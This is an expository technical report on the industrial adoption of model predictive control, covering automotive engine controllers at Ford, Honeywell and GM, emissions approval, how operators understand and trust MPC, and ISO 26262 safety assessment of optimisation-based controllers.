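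For the road test, in a Ford pickup with a 4.6-litre V8 engine, they simplified the design further. MPC controlled only the throttle while the truck's existing controller still controlled the spark, which reduced the table to 7 regions and the worst case to 450 operations. When the driver turned the steering wheel to its end stop, which loads the engine through the power steering pump, engine speed dropped half as far with MPC as with the existing controller and recovered about 10 seconds sooner. In a second test, the air conditioning came on shortly after the power steering load. The existing controller oscillated heavily, while MPC had recovered from the first load before the second arrived.

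The MPC code ran on a separate prototyping computer connected to the ECU, so the road test showed that the controller worked on a real engine but not that it would fit into an ECU. The evidence that it would fit came from the operation count.

In 2008 the engineers thought that leaving the spark to the old controller reduced performance only slightly. But in later tests that Hrovat and colleagues describe, an MPC controller that set both throttle and spark kept the engine steady under the double load, while the throttle-only version did noticeably worse. The throttle-only version had no information about the spark reserve, which was almost used up. Better control allowed Ford to reduce the spark reserve, which improved fuel economy at idle by about 4.5% in drive and 6.5% in neutral. The saving over a whole journey would be smaller, since a car idles for only part of it.

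Several Ford projects depended on finding an easier problem that was close enough to the real one. *Model Predictive Control of Engine Speed During Vehicle Deceleration* (Di Cairano, Doering and colleagues, 2014) describes the task of keeping the engine close to the speed of the transmission's turbine without letting the two speeds cross. While a car slows down, its engine torque is the product of a base torque, set by the airflow, and a ratio, set by the spark. Multiplying these two unknowns makes the model nonlinear. Engineers replaced them with a single unknown, the torque itself, and made its limits depend on the base torque. For example, if the base torque is 100 newton metres and the ratio may range from 0.5 to 1, the torque may range from 50 to 100 newton metres. This change made the model and its limits linear. Di Cairano reports that the resulting controller could run more than 60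 times a second.

Ford did something similar for a series hybrid, a car in which the engine only drives a generator and an electric motor turns the wheels. Earlier controllers designed to minimise fuel use directly were too complex for a vehicle, so Ford's controller instead smoothed the engine's power and let the battery absorb the rapid changes. This problem was small enough for an explicit solution, and the controller ran in the prototype's standard engine control unit. On a roller test bench, it used about 5% less fuel than two comparison strategies.

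Ford also tried MPC on functions that directly affect safety. An early traction controller solved its control problem every 20 milliseconds on a Pentium II laptop in the car. A later system coordinated steering and braking every 50 milliseconds to keep a skidding car under control. In one test, the car failed to complete a double lane change properly without it. These were prototypes on test tracks, and a carmaker would need far more evidence than a successful lane change before letting software steer customers' cars.

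### Honeywell's diesel engine

In 2008, Stewart, at Honeywell, and Borrelli, at the University of California, Berkeley, ran their controller for a 2.2-litre turbodiesel engine on an ordinary industrial ECU with a 40 MHz processor and 2 megabytes of flash memory. To hold the intake pressure and airflow at their targets, the controller adjusted the vanes of the turbocharger's turbine and a valve that returns some exhaust gas to the intake. It could also keep emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a pollutant that exhaust recirculation helps to reduce, within a limit.

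This engine is strongly nonlinear. Closing the turbine vanes increases the airflow up to a point, then reduces it. A controller with a single linear model would move the vanes the wrong way in part of the range, so Stewart and Borrelli used a separate linear model and table for each operating region. The controller assumed that the region stayed the same over the whole prediction horizon, because allowing for changes would have needed more memory and computing power than the ECU had.

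In refineries, MPC usually sent targets to PID loops below it. In cars, it replaced low-level controllers and received its targets and limits from a supervisory program above it. Those limits could change at any moment, for instance during a cold start, so they had to be inputs to the table. This arrangement let carmakers replace one part of their existing software without redesigning the rest.

In the tests, the engine ran at 2,500 rpm with a fixed amount of fuel, and the controller updated its commands every 100 milliseconds. The NOx limit was a soft constraint, which Stewart and Borrelli lowered step by step while the pressure and airflow targets changed.

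| NOx limit (parts per million) | Penalty weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000,000 | Followed the targets, with the limit playing no part |
| 410 | 1,000,000 | Stable, and adapted to the limit |
| 390 | 1,000,000 | Unstable, with large swings in both actuators |
| 390 | 1,000 | Stable, and met the limit |

The instability came from the heavy penalty combined with errors in the model. When the predicted NOx is above the limit, a heavy penalty makes the controller react strongly to get back below it. For the tank, a heavily penalised limit placed at the target would nearly double the pump's response to small positive deviations, from half of the deviation to almost all of it. If the model is wrong, a response this strong can overshoot and cause another violation. In Zafiriou's example in the previous section, a limit added for safety similarly made a stable loop unstable.

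Tests that stopped at 410 would have passed a controller that failed at 390. Stewart and Borrelli did not think a lower penalty was a general solution, because retuning is very complex when an engine has to work over a wide range. Their later version checked whether the targets were achievable within the current limits and, if they were not, stopped following them and concentrated on the limits. This check took little computation because the engineers could compute the set of achievable targets for each operating region in advance.

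### General Motors and a solver in the ECU

General Motors (GM) had also worked with Honeywell. *Enabling Powertrain Variants through Efficient Controls Development* (2014) includes their joint results on a diesel engine, obtained using Honeywell's MPC design software, OnRAMP. For its petrol engines, GM turned to ODYS, an Italian specialist in MPC software. *Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production* (Bemporad, Bernardini and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that GM had scheduled for production from that year. Bemporad had been the lead author of the 2002 work on explicit MPC, but this controller solved an optimisation problem in the ECU at every step instead of using a table.

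The controller makes a turbocharged engine deliver the torque that the driver requests. It has four actuators:

- the throttle
- the wastegate, a valve that lets exhaust gas bypass the turbocharger's turbine
- the intake camshaft, which sets when the intake valves open
- the exhaust camshaft, which does the same for the exhaust valves

Many combinations of these settings give the same torque, but they differ in fuel use and in how quickly the engine can respond to the next request. GM's engineers specified fuel-efficient settings for steady driving. The controller balances keeping to those settings against delivering the requested torque, and keeps inputs and outputs within their limits while the engine moves from one condition to another.

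Like Honeywell's design, it consists of a set of linear MPC controllers, and the software switches between them according to the engine's operating conditions. The engineers fitted each linear model to measurements from real engines, as refinery engineers had fitted theirs to data from plant tests. Each controller also has a Kalman filter, which estimates the engine's state by combining the model's prediction with the latest measurements.

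A table would have been awkward for an engine with this many actuators. If a controller planned only two moves for each of four actuators, each of the eight moves could be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. This gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations before counting any limits on the outputs, and every operating condition would need its own table. An online solver stores only the problem data for each condition, but the developers must show that it always finishes in time. ODYS supplied a configurable core program, and the two companies worked together to speed it up and validate it in production ECUs.

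Bemporad and colleagues say that the controller improves fuel economy and driving feel by coordinating the actuators better than more classical methods, and that it tolerates sensor noise, changes in the weather and differences between individual engines. Tolerating differences between engines matters more in a car than in a refinery, because one set of models has to serve every engine of that design. They also expected to adapt the method quickly to other engine types. GM could therefore spread the development cost over several products, whereas a plant's step tests yield a model for that plant only.

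A companion paper, *Supervisory Model Predictive Control of a Powertrain with a Continuously Variable Transmission* (Bemporad, Bernardini and colleagues, 2018), describes a second controller that GM had scheduled for production from 2018. It uses MPC to choose the engine torque and the gear ratio together. A continuously variable transmission can take any ratio within its range, so many combinations give the same torque at the wheels, and the controller looks for an economical one. It also solves a constrained optimisation problem at every step.

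The GM case is the best-documented example of a carmaker accepting a solver in a production ECU. It shows that GM, with its own money and reputation at stake, was satisfied with its tests. But the developers wrote both papers, which appeared before or around the start of production. Independent figures on how many cars GM built with these controllers, how many hours they ran and how often they failed are hard to find, and without them nobody outside the companies can calculate a failure rate.

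### Other production claims and later research

Garrett Motion, the turbocharger company that Honeywell spun off in 2018, took over OnRAMP. *NMPC Framework for Automotive* (Youssef, 2021), a set of company slides, states that Garrett has "MPC in production" and that its quadratic programming solvers are in mass production. The slides don't name any car models or give the number of vehicles, so they are weaker evidence than the GM papers, which at least identify the manufacturer and describe the engine's controls.

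Youssef also presents a newer tool for nonlinear MPC, which uses a nonlinear model directly instead of switching between linear ones. It is meant for ECUs with processors of about 200 MHz and 128 kilobytes of working memory. In a cruise control test with a prediction horizon of 40 steps, the tool needed 1.1 milliseconds and 4.4 kilobytes of memory for each solution, while other tools needed about 6 to 15 milliseconds and at least 92 kilobytes. Garrett obtained the times by scaling desktop measurements by a factor of 25. Scaling is the least precise of the estimation methods that Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky list, and their hardware comparison suggests a factor nearer 100. With a factor of 100, each solution would still take only 4.4 milliseconds, and this controller needs one every 500 milliseconds.

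ODYS now sells a general MPC library. MathWorks' product page *ODYS Embedded MPC* describes the library's code as following MISRA-C, a set of C programming rules that many carmakers use, and as having a predictable worst-case execution time. Such a time bound is useful only if a proof or thorough measurement supports it. The library can also use neural networks as prediction models. Engineers then still write down the objective and the limits, but the model that relates commands to results comes from training.

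Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky wrote in 2017 that, until very recently, linear MPC had been the only realistic choice for cars. Researchers have since tested nonlinear versions on the road. The engine study *In-Vehicle Realization of Nonlinear MPC for Gasoline Two-Stage Turbocharging Airpath Control* (2017) identifies a problem that a faster processor does not solve. The controller must keep the turbochargers below a speed that could damage them, but production cars typically have no sensor for this speed. How well the controller enforces the limit therefore depends on how accurately it can estimate the speed.

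Much of the newer research concerns electric cars and automated driving. *Model Predictive Control Used in Passenger Vehicles* (Charest-Finn and Pejhan, 2024) reviews work on braking, steering, electric drive and driver assistance. *Real-time Nonlinear MPC Strategy with Full Vehicle Validation for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a trial of nonlinear MPC for automated driving on a Ford Focus. In May 2026, Lima, an engineer at a truck maker, lectured on MPC for driverless trucks (*MPC for autonomous heavy vehicles*).

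### What emissions authorities approve

Stewart and Borrelli list certification among the stages an engine controller goes through, between calibration and maintenance. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against safety standards, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must issue a certificate of conformity for emissions before a manufacturer may sell a new model. The manufacturer runs test cars on rollers through fixed speed profiles, collects the exhaust and compares the amount of each pollutant per mile with the legal limit. The EPA repeats some of these tests. In the European Union, a national authority grants type approval on similar evidence, and since 2017 the procedure for new models has included drives on public roads.

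The limits apply to exhaust emissions, whatever method controls the engine, so a manufacturer does not have to prove to the emissions authority that its solver finds the optimum. A car passes if it stays within the limits, even if the solver sometimes returns a poor answer. Honeywell's published experiment would have fallen far short of supporting such an approval, because it covered one engine speed and one fuel quantity, while a test cycle moves through many.

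Rules on diagnostics also concern results. A car must detect faults that would raise its emissions well above the limits, and must then switch on a warning lamp. The manufacturer demonstrates this by fitting worn or faulty parts to a test car and checking that the lamp comes on. An MPC system must work with these checks like any other controller, and the authority does not need to follow its calculations.

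Authorities do ask about software that changes how the emission controls work. US federal rules require manufacturers to disclose every "auxiliary emission control device", which includes any software function that adjusts the emission controls in response to something it senses, such as temperature or vehicle speed. The rules forbid defeat devices, which are functions that weaken the emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. EU law has a similar ban. The need to look beyond test results became obvious in 2015, when the EPA announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that passed the official test using software that recognised the test and fully applied the emission controls only then.

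A manufacturer would probably have to disclose a NOx limit or penalty weight in an MPC controller that changes with the outside temperature. Engineers can find it because someone had to write it into the optimisation problem. A neural network trained to control the engine directly could learn the same behaviour from its data, for example if the cold-weather training runs happened to favour performance over clean exhaust. The manufacturer would then have to discover the behaviour through testing before disclosing it.

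## What operators, calibration engineers and assessors needed explained

Plant operators, calibration engineers and assessors ask different questions about an MPC system. An operator sees a valve moving and has to decide whether to leave the controller on. A calibration engineer, who adjusts a car's controllers until it drives well, needs to know which number to change when the car feels wrong. An assessor needs to trace each requirement to the part of the design that should meet it, and to evidence that the part does so.

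According to Yokogawa's *Advanced Process Control for the Process Industry*, MPC is popular partly because operators and engineers can easily understand it without special training. Yokogawa sells such systems, but researchers make similar claims. *ExAMPC* (Allamaa, Patrinos and Son, 2025) attributes the lasting popularity of model-based control to its transparency and predictability, though it notes that nonlinear MPC faces obstacles to adoption.

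### What the controller can show an operator

Besides the command, an MPC system can display the predicted path of each variable, the limits that currently restrict the plan, and the shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier, of each of those limits. The shadow price is the rate at which the minimum value of the objective function would fall if someone loosened the limit slightly.

In the tank example, with its cost of (x + u)² + u² and its pump limit of 1 centimetre per step, the best command at x = 3 is u = −1, which gives a cost of 2² + 1² = 5. The slope of the cost there is 2x + 4u = 2, so raising the pump limit slightly would reduce the cost by about 2 per extra centimetre. This rate is the shadow price of the limit. For example, a limit of 1.1 centimetres would reduce the cost to 1.9² + 1.1² = 4.82, a saving of 0.18, or 1.8 per extra centimetre. The shadow price applies only to small changes.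 Raising the limit to 1.5 centimetres would save 0.5 in total, and raising it further would save nothing more.

An operator could conclude that the pump is running at full power, that the level will still be 2 centimetres too high after this step, and that only a stronger pump would bring it down faster. At x = 1, the command is −0.5 and the Lagrange multiplier for the pump limit is zero. In this case the pump has spare capacity, and the level falls slowly because the cost function also penalises pumping.

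Many refinery systems choose their steady targets with a linear program (LP), an optimisation problem with a linear cost and linear constraints. The cost is in money, so the price of a limit is in dollars per unit, which makes it easier to interpret. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) notes that tracking the active limits can help show which bottleneck is worth removing.

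A correct command from model predictive control (MPC) can puzzle an operator who cannot see which limits are active. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, gives the example of a paper machine with two steam-heated dryer sections and a moisture target at each of two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. With two separate loops, one moisture returns to its target, while the other stays off because its steam pressure has reached the upper limit. MPC lets the first moisture fall below its target to bring the second closer to its own. To someone used to separate loops, this looks like an overreaction. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted values, highlighting the active limits and talking through examples like this one.

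Early MPC displays spread tables of numbers over several pages. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed how operators worked with MPC and found that these tables gave them too little help in monitoring the controller or diagnosing its problems. They designed a graphical display to replace the tables.

### Where the explanation gives out

The paper machine has two inputs and two outputs, while large industrial controllers have tens to hundreds of each. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) calls the LP in such controllers a white-box model, but says engineers often struggle to understand abnormal behaviour. It proposes using the shadow prices to work out which inputs are being used to control which outputs.

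An LP can also make large moves in response to small changes. Its solution lies at a corner of the permitted region, and Kano and Ogawa's *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* warns that the targets can suddenly jump from one corner to another. Suppose a plant has 10 tonnes of feed an hour for two furnaces, each of which can take at most 8. Furnace A earns $50 a tonne and furnace B earns $49, so the LP sends 8 tonnes to A and 2 to B. If B's earnings rise to $51, the LP sends 2 tonnes to A and 8 to B. The display correctly shows the price of A's limit dropping from $1 to zero and the price of B's limit rising from zero to $1, but the operator has to move 6 tonnes an hour between furnaces to earn $508 an hour instead of $502.

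Outside such money-based problems, shadow prices depend on numbers that have no physical meaning. Multiplying the tank's whole cost function by ten leaves every command unchanged but raises the price of the pump limit at x = 3 from 2 to 20. Adding the soft limit of 1.5 centimetres on the next level raises the price from 2 to 1,002 if the penalty is 1,000 times the square of the violation, or to 102 if it is 100 times the square. The pump receives the same command, −1, in all these cases.

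Soft constraints can also obscure which limit matters most. In the basic form that Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky give, all the softened limits share one variable, s, for the size of the violation. If a disturbance makes one limit impossible to meet and raises s to 0.5, the controller can exceed every other softened limit by up to 0.5 without further penalty. An operator would see several violations and could not tell which one was unavoidable. More advanced designs give each limit its own variable and penalty.

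A wrong model can produce a consistent but false explanation. Suppose the tank's real pump is half as strong as the one in the model. At x = 3 the display shows a shadow price of 2 for the pump limit, but the true value is 0.5, so a pump upgrade would at first bring only a quarter of the expected benefit. Operators could discover the error by comparing predicted levels with measured ones, but in a large controller with hundreds of models, a diagnosis can take days or weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal. Many engineers therefore use simple models with a gain, a delay and a response time for each pair of variables. Forbes and colleagues explain that these models are less accurate, but that a non-expert can check whether the three numbers are plausible.

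Researchers have also tried explanation methods from machine learning. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, trained a neural network to imitate an MPC system on a simulated reactor. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from its inputs. When they changed the feed concentration, SHAP gave it the largest share of the change in coolant temperature, as a chemical engineer would expect. But SHAP explained the neural network, which may behave differently from the MPC optimiser, and no operators took part in the test. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* builds explanations from the optimiser's own multipliers, knowledge of the process and a statistical search for causes.

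### Which number to change

Engineers calibrate a PID controller mostly by adjusting its gains. For MPC they have to choose a model, a horizon and a set of cost weights, and Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky note that basic control courses often don't teach this. Many engineers also work on controllers they did not design. *[Demo] Explainable MPC Control* (2025), a post about industrial practice, describes engineers taking over controllers from former colleagues or suppliers, with little documentation or source code.

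Stewart and Borrelli write that the older methods, hand-tuned PID controllers and lookup tables, also took engine makers a lot of engineering hours and time on the engine test bench. MPC simplifies part of this work because engineers can write a pressure limit directly into the optimization problem, instead of tuning gains and adding protective logic until the engine stays within it.

A request for more comfort is harder to translate. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky offer a rough guide to the weights that often affect each quality:

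| Desired quality | What the engineer penalises |
|---|---|
| Accurate tracking | Output error |
| Low energy use | Size of the inputs |
| Less noise, vibration and harshness | Acceleration of the outputs, rate of change of the inputs |
| Consistent behaviour | Velocity of the outputs, rate of change of the inputs |
| Comfort | Acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the outputs, rate of change of the inputs |

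The rate of change of the inputs appears in three rows, so an engineer who raises its weight to stop a vibration also changes comfort and consistency. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky stress that the right choices depend on the application and that weights only set relative priorities. Raising the weight on one output may slow the control of another.

It is also hard to judge a weight's effect from its size. If the tank's cost is (x + u)² + w·u², the best command within the pump's limits is u = −x/(1 + w). The pump then removes 91% of the deviation in one step with w = 0.1, 50% with w = 1, 9% with w = 10, and 1% with w = 100. Forbes and colleagues show the same pattern for a controller with one input and one output. They tried five weights from 0.1 to 1,000 on the input's movement, and had to change the weight tenfold to get each distinct response. Ruling out the two most aggressive settings still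 left a range from 10 to 1,000, and a larger controller has many such weights.

### What an assessor can trace

A requirement that limits an input is simple to trace. The requirement that the pump never exceed 1 centimetre per step corresponds to one line of the optimisation problem, and an assessor can check that every command obeys it. But safety and emissions requirements usually limit outputs, such as a level, a temperature or a pollutant. Designers usually soften these limits, which means the controller may break them at a penalty. An assessor tracing a requirement to keep the level below 1.5 centimetres therefore has to examine the soft constraint, its penalty weight, the model and the state estimate.

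In Honeywell's diesel tests, the same NOx limit of 390 parts per million gave stable control with one penalty weight and large swings with another. An assessor who found the limit in the code would have confirmed what the designers intended, but would still have needed tests or a proof to know how the engine behaved. A price or a predicted path can't replace those tests or that proof, because it explains one command in one state, and the assessor needs a claim that covers every state the engine can reach.

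A stability proof could provide such a claim for the model. But many of these proofs need a constraint on where each plan must end, and Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky report that automotive engineers have made little use of such constraints. The engineers work with short horizons and imperfect models, so the constraint could leave the solver without a solution.

### Why operators switched controllers off

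According to an article in Oil & Gas Journal, advanced controllers ran 86% of the time on average in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. The article also estimates that 25% of MPC applications fail within months of commissioning, and another 40% within about three years, for lack of support and monitoring. These estimates deserve less weight than the uptime figures because the article gives no data for them and its second part was to present a software product for maintaining controllers.

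Similarly, an Oklahoma State University dissertation, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, cites a typical life of 18 to 48 months for advanced control projects, on process units that last 20 to 30 years, although the projects usually pay for themselves within a year. In a 2012 lecture, however, the Norwegian oil company Statoil listed operator training as a step in its MPC projects, followed by normal operation with a target of at least 99% of the time.

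Uptime can overstate how much a controller does. In a discussion published by AFPM, the US refiners' association, one speaker said that beginners check whether the controller is on, and that the next stage is to check whether it moves the valves. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the industry, describes a refinery cracker whose operators had gradually narrowed the limits on nearly every variable until the optimiser had no room to act. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

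His other reasons for switch-offs include missing constraints, outdated models, and operators who missed the training or prefer to run the unit themselves. When one part of a large controller performs badly, operators tend to switch off all of it. Forbes and colleagues list this risk and the difficulty of understanding a large controller among the reasons to split it into smaller ones, even though a single controller can optimise the whole process.

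An operator who switches off a controller with a bad model may be making the right decision, and a persuasive explanation would then do harm. Forbes and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which operators leave everything to MPC and blame it for every problem. A practitioner in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the valves, and that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations. Operators may therefore be out of practice when they have to take over in an emergency.

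### Understanding or results

The field evidence suggests that good results and operators' freedom to intervene did more than explanations to bring MPC into plants. Vendors had installed thousands of applications by 1999, three years before Guerlain and colleagues reported that the displays did not serve operators well. Operators could also override the controller. Boder says that most plants let operators change limits and drop non-critical variables, while a few let them do little more than switch the controller on and off.

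A 2009 survey of Japanese companies, reported by Kano and Ogawa, covered 305 MPC applications. When asked for the major key to success, respondents named careful modelling in 37% of answers, suitability for the objective in 33%, and the education of operators and engineers in 15%. The main maintenance problems were passing on engineering know-how (44%) and responding to deteriorating performance (33%). Control engineers answered these questions, so the survey may understate what operators needed.

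Kano and Ogawa also quote a skilled operator from the olefins plant with the 603-output controller. The operators had run one column at constant pressure for more than 20 years. MPC lowered the pressure, which improved the separation and raised production. The operator was astonished at how much money the plant had been losing. The explanation came after the result and concerned distillation rather than optimisation.

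Some evidence points the other way. In the same survey, 17 of 19 respondents did not use self-tuning PID controllers, which adjust their own gains. Kano and Ogawa say that engineers and operators vaguely distrusted these controllers as black boxes. They also say that the controllers performed no better than simpler methods, so distrust may not have been the deciding factor. Forbes and colleagues, two of whom worked at Saudi Aramco, discuss the company's plants, which had more than 100 MPC systems. They report that plants used these systems clearly better where operators attended basic MPC training and talked regularly with engineers. They give no figures, and plants that train their operators well may also maintain their controllers better.

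Controlled experiments could separate these effects. Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues (2016) built a simulated control room for this purpose, described in *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators*. Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) proposed another in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* and noted that few studies had measured operators' difficulties with MPC. A fair test would give two groups of similar operators the same controller, one with explanations and one without, and include some faults. It would count how often each group switched the controller off when it was working properly and left it on when it was not.

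## Car safety standards meet optimisation-based controllers, 2011 to 2026

Carmakers judge the safety of electronic steering and braking mainly by ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011. It adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and the engineers who wrote it were thinking of airbags and stability control in cars with a human driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) examines how far it also suits controllers built on MPC or machine learning.

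### Why carmakers follow a voluntary standard

ISO 26262 is not a law in the United States or the European Union, and it matters mostly in court after an accident. In the EU, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault. Some countries, including Germany, make an exception if the manufacturer can prove that nobody could have recognised or avoided the defect with the technology of the time. Schildbach writes that experts treat ISO 26262 as a more or less complete record of that technology, so a company that ignored it would struggle to use this defence. Only some US states allow the defence, but a manufacturer there has a stronger case if it can show it matched the industry's best practice.

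In 2018 Schildbach knew of few or no court cases involving the standard and expected most disputes to be settled out of court. The legal pressure therefore came from how lawyers expected courts to rule.

Steering also needs type approval in the EU. UN Regulation 79 requires the manufacturer to present the safety concept of its electronic steering controls to the approval authority's technical experts, and the manufacturer can take much of that material from its ISO 26262 work.

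### Grading a lane-keeping function

NHTSA commissioned a worked example of the standard's early steps, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018). It analyses a generic system that keeps a car in its lane with continuous steering corrections. The analysis assumes no particular control method, so its results also apply to an MPC design. Such a design might predict the car's path over the next few seconds and solve a QP for the steering torque every 50 milliseconds, with a hard limit on the torque and a soft limit on the distance from the lane's centre.

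Engineers begin with the item definition, which describes what the function does, where it may operate and where its boundaries lie. Becker and colleagues included the lane cameras, the control module and the driver's switches, and left the steering and brakes to separate studies. Schildbach warns that this step can become unmanageable for automated cars, because the list of roads, weather conditions, animals and other drivers is open-ended. Restricting the car to a well-defined environment keeps the list manageable.

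In the hazard analysis, engineers ask of each function what happens if it fails, acts too strongly or too weakly, acts intermittently, acts in the wrong direction, acts without a request or gets stuck. Becker and colleagues combined this method with a search for unsafe commands and identified five hazards: too little steering, too much steering, sudden loss of the function, a faulty handover to the driver, and interference with other systems such as stability control.

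Engineers then rate each hazard in specific driving situations. Severity runs from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (fatal injuries), exposure from 0 to 4 (very frequent), and controllability from 0 to 3 (difficult or impossible for the driver to control). If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL):

| Sum | Grade |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
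| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

In one situation that Becker and colleagues rated, a car steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. The severity is 3, and the exposure is 4 because such driving makes up more than a tenth of operating time. If the driver is not paying attention, controllability is 3, so the sum is 10 and the grade is D. They graded the same hazard B with an attentive driver, which at the same severity and exposure corresponds to a controllability of 1, meaning that the driver can simply steer back.

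They considered inattentive drivers even for systems that require constant supervision, because of several reports of misuse. One study they cite found that a distracted driver needs about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, while others suggest that the driver's attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds.

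Becker and colleagues gave too much steering an ASIL grade of D, even with an attentive driver. They assumed no limit on the system's torque, so a system too weak to overpower the driver might get a lower grade. For cars that drive themselves without supervision, Schildbach expects a controllability rating of 3 almost everywhere, which moves most of their safety goals towards the top grades.

### From safety goals to requirements

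Each hazard leads to a safety goal with the same grade, such as preventing excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane. The safety concept then sets out how the system will detect faults and what it will do about them. Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements from their five goals, 20 of them for the control module. Three of these bear directly on an optimiser:

- The module must compute the steering correction within a fixed time.
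- It must check that the result is valid and correct.
- If the result exceeds the torque limit, it must switch to a safe state and warn the driver.

Becker and colleagues did not specify the time in the first requirement. An MPC developer has to choose a value and then show that the solver meets it, usually by bounding its worst-case execution time (WCET).

The safe state depends on the driver. If the driver is attentive, the system can switch itself off at once. Otherwise it has to keep steering after a fault until someone takes over or the car has stopped. One way to do this is to run three controllers and ignore any that disagrees with the other two. If all three ran the same MPC program, this would catch a broken computer but not a programming error, because all three would make the same mistake. Schildbach notes that the 2011 edition mostly assumed functions that could safely switch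 off, and he expected the second edition, due later in 2018, to deal with functions that must stay available.

### What the standard asks of a solver

Each software component is assigned the highest grade among the requirements it implements. Schildbach explains that software faults are design errors, which testing alone cannot rule out, so the standard relies heavily on a controlled development process. Engineers write requirements, design and code against them, and then test the units, the integrated software and the car. For the lane-keeping MPC, a test engineer might deliberately corrupt the solver's output and check that the system reaches its safe state in time.

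Schildbach considers it particularly hard to verify a safety goal fixed in advance when a controller's safety depends on many tuning parameters. Changing one of the weights can disrupt such a controller, as happened in Honeywell's diesel tests.

**ASIL decomposition.** Engineers may lower a component's grade if another, sufficiently independent component can meet the same safety goal alone. For example, they can split an ASIL D requirement into ASIL D for one component and ordinary quality management for the other. In the lane-keeping system, a short program between the solver and the steering motor could cap the torque at a level the driver can easily overpower. Developers could build that program to ASIL D and, for the goal of preventing too much steering, treat the optimiser as ordinary software.

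The cap works only with an attentive driver, since even a weak torque in the wrong direction will eventually take an unsupervised car out of its lane. It also can't correct too little steering, because it can only reduce torque. An unsupervised car therefore needs a second source of steering commands. A second solver with the same model would be a poor choice, because an error in the model would affect both solvers. Even different programs may not be independent enough. Schildbach cites experiments in which separate teams writing the same software were likely to make the same errors.

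A solver that runs too long could delay the braking software on the same computer, and one that writes to the wrong memory address could corrupt it. Developers must either rule out such effects, which is called freedom from interference, or develop all the software on that computer to the highest safety grade any of it requires. The usual safeguards are hardware that blocks access to other programs' memory, a watchdog that enforces the order and duration of tasks, and protected messages between computers. Schildbach expects freedom from interference to be a big challenge in automated cars, which tend to put many functions on one central computer.

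The design of the solver can help a controller meet car safety standards. *AutoMPC* (Schildbach and Pflughaupt, 2025) presents a program that generates MPC code in C for automated driving. The code reserves all its memory in advance and needs no outside libraries. Its algorithm improves a plan step by step while always keeping it within the constraints, so it has a usable plan even if it has to stop early.

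**Tool qualification.** Many solvers are produced by a code generator, and an error in the generator could end up in every car. Developers following ISO 26262 therefore assess what errors a tool could introduce and, where necessary, qualify the tool. According to MathWorks, the German testing company TÜV SÜD has certified MathWorks' code generator and verification tools for ASIL A to D. The workflow includes running the design model and the generated code on the same inputs and comparing the results, which the standard highly recommends for ASIL C and D. This comparison shows that the code matches the model, but it would not reveal an error in the model itself, such as a wrong description of the car's tyres.

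The standard allows developers to use outside software, including open-source software, if its makers developed it to the necessary safety standards. Schildbach points out that much of the open-source software in automated driving does not meet this condition. ISO has since drafted a separate document, number 8926, on using pre-existing software in safety-related car software. This document matters to a carmaker that wants to use a mature academic solver without rewriting it.

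ASIL D also limits random hardware faults, which may violate a safety goal at most about 10 times in 10⁹ hours. In Schildbach's example, the supplier rates the control computer at 3 faults per 10⁹ hours, which leaves 7 for the sensors and all other hardware. MPC often needs a powerful processor, and analysing such a chip down to its logic gates is impractical.

### How many hours prove a controller safe

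The proven-in-use argument lets a company bypass the development process for an existing component with a good enough service record. The recorded rate must be below one incident in 10⁹ hours for ASIL D and below one in 10⁸ for ASIL C.

A clean record does not prove that the rate is zero. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

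P(no incident) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 70% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the company must collect enough hours, T, that a component with a rate of exactly λ would have had only a 30% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.3 gives T = 1.2/λ, or 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D.

A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year collect 300 million hours a year.

| Confidence | Hours needed without an incident | Years for a million cars |
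|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 billion | 4 |
| 95% | 3.0 billion | 10 |
| 99% | 4.6 billion | 15 |

Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives 70% as the confidence level that ISO 26262 requires, while the corresponding table in IEC 61508 uses 95% and 99%. At 70%, a car component whose true incident rate is exactly at the limit would have a 30% chance of passing. One incident raises the required operating time at that confidence level from 1.2 billion to 2.4 billion hours, or about eight years for this fleet. For ASIL C, the same fleet would need less than five months without an incident.

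Four years is feasible for a large carmaker, but the component has to stay the same. If the company updates its solver every year, it has to show each time that the update does not invalidate the earlier operating hours. The use has to be comparable too. GM's engine controllers may have run for many hours since 2018, but those hours are weak support for a steering controller, which has a different model, limits and inputs.

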